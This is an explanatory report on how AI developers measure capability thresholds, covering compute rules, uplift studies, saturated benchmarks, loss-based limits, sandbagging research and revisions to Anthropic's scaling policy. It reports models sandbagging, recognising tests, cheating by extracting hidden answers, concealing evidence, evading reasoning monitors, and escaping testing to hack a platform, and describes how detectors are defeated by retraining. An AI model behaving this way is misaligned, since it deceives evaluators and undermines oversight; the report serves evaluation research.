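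That conclusion depends on how Anthropic counted computing power. In the same report, Kaplan says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If his figure for a training run leaves out the reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, some of these models may be over the threshold.

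Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Since June 2026 it has asked for the compute threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵, and it applies its own policy to models whether or not the law requires it. A lower threshold would also cover more of its competitors, but a company exploiting the gap in the law would be unlikely to draw attention to it.

California cannot easily close the gap by regulation. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommended changes each year.

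A lower compute threshold would not fix everything either. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One reason, unrelated to compute, may be that the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

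### Novices with and without a model

Compute is the furthest of the five measures from the danger, and novice studies are probably the closest. Many thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps people with little training, and novice studies are meant to observe that help directly. In the design the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and researchers compare the two groups' success rates. Testers call the difference uplift.

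It takes many people to measure uplift well. Suppose that 50 novices work with the model and 50 without, and that the model raises their success rate from 10 to 20 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.071

If the groups succeed at exactly those rates, the 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift from a model that had doubled the success rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the developer would need about 200 people in each group.

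The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If its members have last year's model, the study measures only what the new model adds to it. Each model in a series could then add a little and stay under the threshold, even if the last one gives novices far more help than they had at the start. SALT II's negotiators avoided this problem by comparing new missiles with those that had flown by a fixed date, and a developer could likewise give the comparison group the same tools in every study.

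Even a large and honest study would measure the danger imperfectly. The simulation has to replace the most dangerous materials and steps with harmless ones, and volunteers may not persist as long as someone planning an attack would, so the study could miss real uplift. But success in a simulation may also overstate what a novice could do with real materials.

### What a saturated test can't rule out

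Most tests leave out the people and give problems straight to the model, which is much faster and cheaper. But as models improve, these tests become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and their scores barely distinguish them. This has happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. When it appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93 percent.

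A branch of statistics called item response theory shows how much information goes missing. In its usual form, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about *θ* is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). It is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. At a 98 percent chance, it falls to about a thirteenth of that, so a tester would need 13 times as many questions for the same precision.

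This matters for thresholds because developers mostly use tests to rule capabilities out. If a model fails at tasks much easier than building a weapon, and the testers tried hard to elicit its best performance, the developer has some reason to believe the model is below the threshold. If the model passes nearly everything, the developer can't tell from the result whether its abilities are slightly or far beyond what the test requires. The developer then has to find harder tests, rely on other evidence or act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

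METR's tests had this problem in early 2026. METR rates a task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, compared with four times for a Soviet nuclear test under the disputed factor of two.

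If a framework had set its threshold at 40 hours of skilled work, the test could not have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was already over it, even though the best estimate for the model was less than a third of the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, gave two reasons. The model had nearly exhausted the suite of tasks, and METR had few very long tasks, many with human completion times that it had estimated rather than measured. Measuring them would be expensive because it means paying an expert to work on a task for weeks.

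In November METR updated the suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, and these can still reveal gaps between models and people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But tests that experts must grade are slow, and experts disagree more about taste than about whether a program runs.

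Tests can also overstate what a model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks were different. Still, with a gap that large, a time horizon on a test suite is a poor guide to how much research a model could take over.

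Besides weak elicitation and sandbagging, a developer that wants a low score can simply choose tests that miss the danger.

### One score from many tests

A composite index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so the hard benchmarks can still separate models that have saturated the easy ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model therefore does not need to take every test.

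According to another page of the same notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's own version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. On Anthropic's scale, its best released model in early December, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configuration and its own in their best internal configuration.

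An index of this kind measures general ability rather than any particular dangerous capability. If a model became much better at virology and nothing else, a score based on hundreds of tests might hardly move. No index score corresponds to the point at which a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A developer could also shift the score by changing the mix of tests, and outsiders cannot recalculate it while most of those tests are private.

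### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Its loss is the average surprise at what comes next:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^*L*, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. At a loss of 0.90, the model gives the actual next token a typical probability of about 41 percent, and at 0.70, about 50 percent.

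On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using the measure across the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's abilities come mostly from learning to predict data, and that other techniques largely make use of what the model learns this way. Loss summarizes progress in prediction as one number, does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

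Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when a model's loss on OpenAI's own code falls to about 0.68–0.70. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for reaching that point is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

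The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had reached 0.732. At the recent rate, the next models would enter the window in about two and a half months and leave it about seven weeks later. The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI's test set is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

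A common limit would also need a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would be easy. Agreeing on the test text is harder, because outsiders cannot check results on a private test set, while a public one may end up in training data.

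### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it.

His best evidence is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table gives losses and scores on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only comparisons within a company are meaningful.

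| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...". This is a serious fault in a limit, because a developer that stays within it has shown very little about what its finished model can do.

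These examples all date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and most of its gains came from later training. Since early 2026 loss has fallen quickly again, so it may now explain more of the progress. But the relationship is still unstable, since METR found no matching acceleration in composite indices. On 5 December METR suggested that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

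Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make loss look worse. They normally shrink each adjustment to the model towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Training the model on additional objectives can do the same, as can a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data. Customers never see the loss and would not object. A developer that wants a low score on a composite index, by contrast, has to sell a worse product or misreport the result, and auditors might catch the misreporting.

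The point about loss is convincing, and a commenter on Davidmanheim's post made it before Kaplan did. Davidmanheim replied that most alternatives are easier to game, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Kaplan's case for the index is weaker. Commercial pressure discourages developers from lowering the scores of models they sell, but an internal model has no outside customers, so its developer could test it with little elicitation and still use it at full strength for research. His proposal therefore depends on embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with access much like an employee's and could test those models themselves.

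The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push effort into reinforcement learning. Developers would start from smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards, or even slip next-token prediction into the later stage, where the cap would not count it. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense optimisation magnifies any mistake in the rewards. He reports that broken training environments contributed to some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents. He also compares four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets stronger:

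| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also does not test his claim directly, because it varies the strength of the pretrained model, whereas a cap would lead developers to vary the amount of reinforcement learning.

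OpenAI has reason to worry more about pretraining, because stronger pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and on balance he thinks capping pretraining alone is riskier.

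Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both companies want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and both have committed to embedded evaluators. Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a composite index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This last measure is the closest to what both men fear, but METR needed confidential company data to estimate it at Anthropic.

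## Can a model or its developer hide what the model can do?

Few outsiders see the kind of confidential data that METR used at Anthropic. Most see only test scores, and a low score has three possible causes besides inability. The model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The developer may have put little effort into the testing, or tested a version unlike the one people use. The test itself may be flawed, for example because some tasks are broken or the software stops the model before it finishes.

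The score alone can't separate these causes, because each of them turns a right answer into a wrong or missing one. Reading the answers may not help either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a model called Cedar that had to count the musical instruments in a list of household objects. Cedar counted five trombones as one instrument, numbered the chairs in its list while noting that they weren't an instrument, and answered 8. The right answer is 11, which Cedar gave once the researchers supplied a password. A much weaker model that wasn't hiding any ability answered 6, and Cedar's mistake looks no more deliberate than that model's.

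### Models trained to fail

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that people could prompt or train language models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. The same year Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models, which display an ability only when the prompt contains a particular string. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's true ability, which is unknown in an ordinary test. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Greenblatt's group found a few correct demonstrations often unlocked the ability, and that Hofstätter and colleagues later found some locks that only further training could open.

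Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a contest to see whether sandbagging could be detected. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which the red team had trained to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The red team gave two of the other three models odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to draw suspicion.

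In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak, but it also accused all three honest models and declared that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model that the team used as its trusted comparison, padded to look bigger. Yew's ordinary failures looked suspicious because the team expected more from a bigger model.

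For the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task, then looked for a jump in the score. This exposed Cedar and cleared one honest model. But the team ran out of time to try this method on hacking exercises and lost its earlier confidence about Oak, so it finished with two right out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

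The researchers later checked what the training would have done with more time. Training on one demonstration of the test task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training overstated what Oak had been hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so training is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Removal is more useful for a capability threshold, because a developer has to find out what its model can do but doesn't strictly need to know whether the model was holding back.

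This good news has limits. Demonstrations of one kind of task did not reliably unlock a model's ability at another, and there may be no correct demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. Their study can't give reliable detection rates, because it had one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

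### Detectors that the other side can study

The blue team examined each model only once, but a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor could find out what the auditor looks for and retrain the model. Soopal and colleagues simulated this with small open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which they trained to fail school mathematics problems whenever the prompt included notice of an external audit.

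Their main detector compared the text of answers given with and without the announcement. They report its performance as an AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen answer from one group above one from the other. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The detector's AUC began at 0.978. After the researchers twice adjusted the training to remove whatever the detector was picking up, its AUC fell to 0.560, while the announcement still lowered the model's accuracy by 40 points. Each retraining took minutes. The researchers also built the detector knowing which words in the prompt set off the failures, an advantage a real auditor would lack.

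Other detectors, called probes, use the model's internal activity instead of its text. One probe distinguished the sandbagging model from the original perfectly, but it also flagged 99 percent of the answers from models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained a little further) for harmless purposes. It was detecting fine-tuning, which every commercial model has gone through. A probe trained to distinguish sandbagging from harmless fine-tuning worked on the models used to train it, but met the researchers' standard on only one of five new training runs.

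| Method | Access it needs | Sandbagging models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts and probes (Taylor and colleagues) | The model and its internal activity | Caught 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 honest models |
| The same, plus brief training (Taylor and colleagues) | Permission to train the model | Caught 1 of 2; could have caught both with more time | 2 of 3 honest models |
| Text comparison (Soopal and colleagues) | Answers only | AUC 0.978, then 0.451 to 0.576 once the attacker adapted | None on 4 honest models |
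| Probe trained against the original model (Soopal and colleagues) | Internal activity | AUC 1.000 | 99% of answers from harmlessly fine-tuned models |
| Probe trained against harmless fine-tuning (Soopal and colleagues) | Internal activity | Met the standard in 1 of 5 new runs | Up to 65.5% of answers |

False alarms matter most if sandbagging is rare. Suppose a method catches 90 percent of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, which would be far better than the blue team managed. If 50 models in 1,000 are sandbagging, the method flags 45 of them and 95 others, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Such a method would help a tester decide which models to examine more closely, but it couldn't support a charge of bad faith, for much the same reason that one high seismic reading couldn't.

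Soopal and colleagues also tried training as a remedy, but their result seems to contradict the auditing game. After they trained the suspect model on 50 correct solutions, its accuracy under the audit announcement fell from 4 percent to 1 percent. This is probably because their demonstrations did not contain the announcement, so the model was never trained under the condition in which it failed. In the auditing game, the demonstrations came from the same tests that the models were failing. If this explanation is right, testers have to train the model under the exact conditions of the test, including any cue they haven't noticed.

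A simpler way to detect deliberate underperformance is to look for scores below chance. Random guessing on a four-option test averages 25 percent, so a model that scores 5 percent probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that were instructed to underperform, and it did not detect them. One of the models had mostly shifted towards a single answer position, choosing option E 21 percentage points more often than before. That shift would have revealed the underperformance, but a more capable model might underperform without showing such a pattern.

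### Models that recognise a test

A model that underperforms only where it matters has to notice that it is being tested and guess what the result is for. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined this in GPT-5.5 by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to erase some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 still scored 100 percent on two versions of the test and 99.6 percent on a third. But in 52 percent of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples. The model may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have avoided doing so because it recognised the test.

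A model that mentions tests less often may still recognize them. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned less often that it was being tested. Apollo warned that it might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators", the trade publication Forkast reported. At equal reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded.

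Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the two models, compares several ways of measuring a model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers read the model's internal activity by two methods, asked the model afterwards how artificial the situation had seemed, and counted its spontaneous remarks about being tested. All of these measures rose as the scenarios became more contrived, which suggests that they track something real, but they agreed only weakly with one another. By one internal measure, the model reacted to scenarios built from real coding sessions much as it did to real work, while the other internal measure and the model's own answers showed much more suspicion.

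The company also suppressed a pattern inside the model associated with behaving differently under observation. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so its good conduct in testing was partly due to recognising the test. The experiment measured only conduct, so it does not show whether the model would also lower its scores on a test of dangerous ability.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to study that willingness even when nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers give the model harmless data-analysis questions but tell it that the questions test its ability to falsify research, and that a model with too many right answers will be trained to remove this ability. A model that deliberately fails these questions has shown that it might also sandbag on a real test.

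### Weak elicitation and faulty tests

Researchers had to build the sandbagging models described above, but weak elicitation takes no such effort and occurs in routine tests of commercial models. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's token budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at 100 million. A developer that stopped at 10 million would have reported an accurate score that understated what the model could do.

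A model's test scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. The company calls avoidable under-elicitation (failing to draw out a model's full ability) "a measurement failure" and says that testers should report only a lower bound when scores are still climbing.

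In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described its results on dangerous capabilities as lower bounds, although it had made a real effort, including running the model at a more verbose setting than customers could use. That description is honest, but a lower bound can't show that a model is still below a threshold, so capability tests remain open to Kaplan's objection to pretraining loss.

Outsiders often can't judge how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports of that spring, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on listing the conditions under which the developer had made that attempt.

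A developer also has to choose which version of a model to test. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. The choice can decide the result. When the biosecurity group SecureBio gave GPT-5 a set of multi-step biology tasks, the version with safeguards refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of them. But on a written test about pathogens, the version with safeguards scored higher, at 53.7 percent against 42.9 percent. A careful tester would run both versions and take the higher score.

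The two versions can also differ in honesty. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a test in which ordinary GPT-5 reported a false value in 3 percent of runs and helpful-only GPT-5 did so in 93 percent. A finding about one version is therefore weak evidence about the honesty of the other. The United States accused Russia of dividing the 9M729 missile's flights between two launchers so that neither series looked illegal. A developer could likewise divide its evidence between versions, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

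A model can make a test unusable by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
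|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. METR's standard practice of counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable, but it can understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut when it could have solved the task properly.

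### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Sometimes a developer deliberately weakens a released model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It added extra safeguards to the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which it released only to selected partners. If a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. According to the 319-page system card, Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would make those answers less effective without notifying users.

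Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it anti-science (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic defended the policy by saying it did not want to speed up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, in a passage preserved in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

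That figure is reassuring for ordinary customers but irrelevant to an evaluator, because a test of a model's ability to do frontier AI research consists largely of the requests that the limits targeted. An outside tester with public access could have recorded low scores throughout and attributed them to the model's lack of ability. Anthropic also has a capability threshold for AI research. The company's own tests had less of this problem, because it used Mythos 5 when it wanted to measure the underlying model.

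Anthropic disclosed its policy on the limits but concealed whether it had applied them to any particular answer. The critics Goldman quotes complained about lost access and concentrated power, and none pointed to a test score that the limits had lowered. The episode is better evidence that a developer can secretly make a product underperform than that a developer has done so to deceive an evaluator.

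Anthropic reversed the policy and recorded the change in the system card's changelog on 11 June, two days after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and quicker to ship. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

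Visible safeguards also distort scores, though testers can at least see them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, the score was 93 percent, the second best Vals AI had recorded on that test. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 56 percent, in 94th place. On another test, Fable 5 declined about 35 percent of tasks, and some of the switches to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log. These scores describe what the public can get from the product, but a threshold concerns the underlying model, which staff, trusted partners or a thief could use without the safeguards.

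### The assurance checklist

A low score can be misleading for reasons that only the developer knows. For example, Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed Mythos 5's written reasoning to grading in a small fraction of its training. A model trained that way may learn to keep damaging thoughts out of its written reasoning, and a tester who read that reasoning for signs of sandbagging would then find none.

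METR sought such facts when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 by giving OpenAI a set of questions it called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning then helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect misconduct.

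The public can't check how demanding the questions were. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording and further details, and that none of its redactions affected its conclusions. METR has since widened the approach. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims in the pilot's questionnaire and gave METR a "railfree" version of the model.

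A checklist has the same weakness as the tonnage figures that navies declared between the world wars, because the party with something to hide fills it in. But it does require the company to make specific statements. If a company tests lazily and publishes a low score, nobody can point to a lie, but if it states that it made no stronger version of the model, an employee who knows otherwise can report that the statement is false.

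### In the laboratory and in use

Almost all the strong evidence of sandbagging comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. Meinke and colleagues reported in 2024 that some frontier models schemed spontaneously, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that this included strategic underperformance. This is only a partial exception, because the researchers had constructed the scenarios to give the models a motive.

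Developers have looked for the same thing in their own tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had another Claude model check 2,440 transcripts from tests of biology, cyber and AI-research ability for signs of refusal or deliberate error. Staff read the nine transcripts the grader flagged. In two of them, a helpful-only version of the model wrote that it did not intend to try very hard at one part of a biosecurity task, out of concern about harm. In six others, that version considered refusing but went ahead. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final model. It thought the helpful-only version's hesitation was unlikely to have had much effect, but acknowledged that it added some uncertainty to the biology results.

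This evidence is useful, but the grader could catch only reluctance that showed in the text, and Cedar left no such signs in the auditing game. The hesitant transcripts also show a reason for underperformance that has nothing to do with self-preservation. A developer trains its model to avoid causing harm, and some of that training still affects the version meant to reveal the worst the model can do.

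For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging. Its other admissions give reason for caution about how much such monitoring would catch. In one test, Mythos 5 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitoring model that could read its reasoning. It almost never succeeded with the standard prompt, but a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2 percent, close to the 14.4 percent it managed when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the first result understated the model's ability to act covertly, so weak elicitation can affect even tests of whether a model could hide something. By August the company was less confident about an unreleased successor than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic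 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

On the evidence so far, a misleadingly low score today is more likely to come from weak elicitation or worn-out tests than from sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Nobody has clearly observed a released model sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test, but that absence is weaker evidence for each new model, because models are getting better at the skills sandbagging requires. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, it would probably catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. No ordinary test before release could settle whether such a model was behaving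 better or hiding its misbehavior.

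## How have AI developers rewritten their thresholds as models approached them?

When tests no longer show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, its developer can build better tests, add safeguards as a precaution, or change the threshold. Anthropic has done all three. It has revised its RSP eight times since September 2023 and logs each revision publicly, so its record is the easiest to follow. Some revisions fixed faults in the wording, while others removed promises shortly before the company would have had to keep them.

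### A margin becomes a forecast

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. One trigger for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen the original level partly to have a threshold in place while it learned more, and later decided that such abilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The change was probably a refinement, because the checkpoint still gave a warning.

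The same revision removed the sixfold safety margin, and the case for that change is weaker. The margin was measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A model passed only if a model with six times its effective compute would still be below the threshold. Anthropic tested again after each fourfold increase, so a model that had barely passed should still have had a 1.5-fold margin at its next test. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute grew an average of 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about six months.

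Anthropic replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how much further training would improve test results. It said the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be. That was true, but such uncertainty is usually a reason for a wider margin.

The revision also replaced predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that this left the decision to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models. Another commenter replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report making the case for safety. That role is narrower than the critic suggested, but the chief executive would still have the same incentive when judging the report.

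### Two promises dropped in 2025

Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The revision also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold into two levels.

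The explanation is reasonable, but the old promise required Anthropic to define the next tests before it knew how its models would score on them. The company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. The old promise would have required it to publish ASL-4 tests by then. In February 2026, it acknowledged that its higher levels were still largely undefined.

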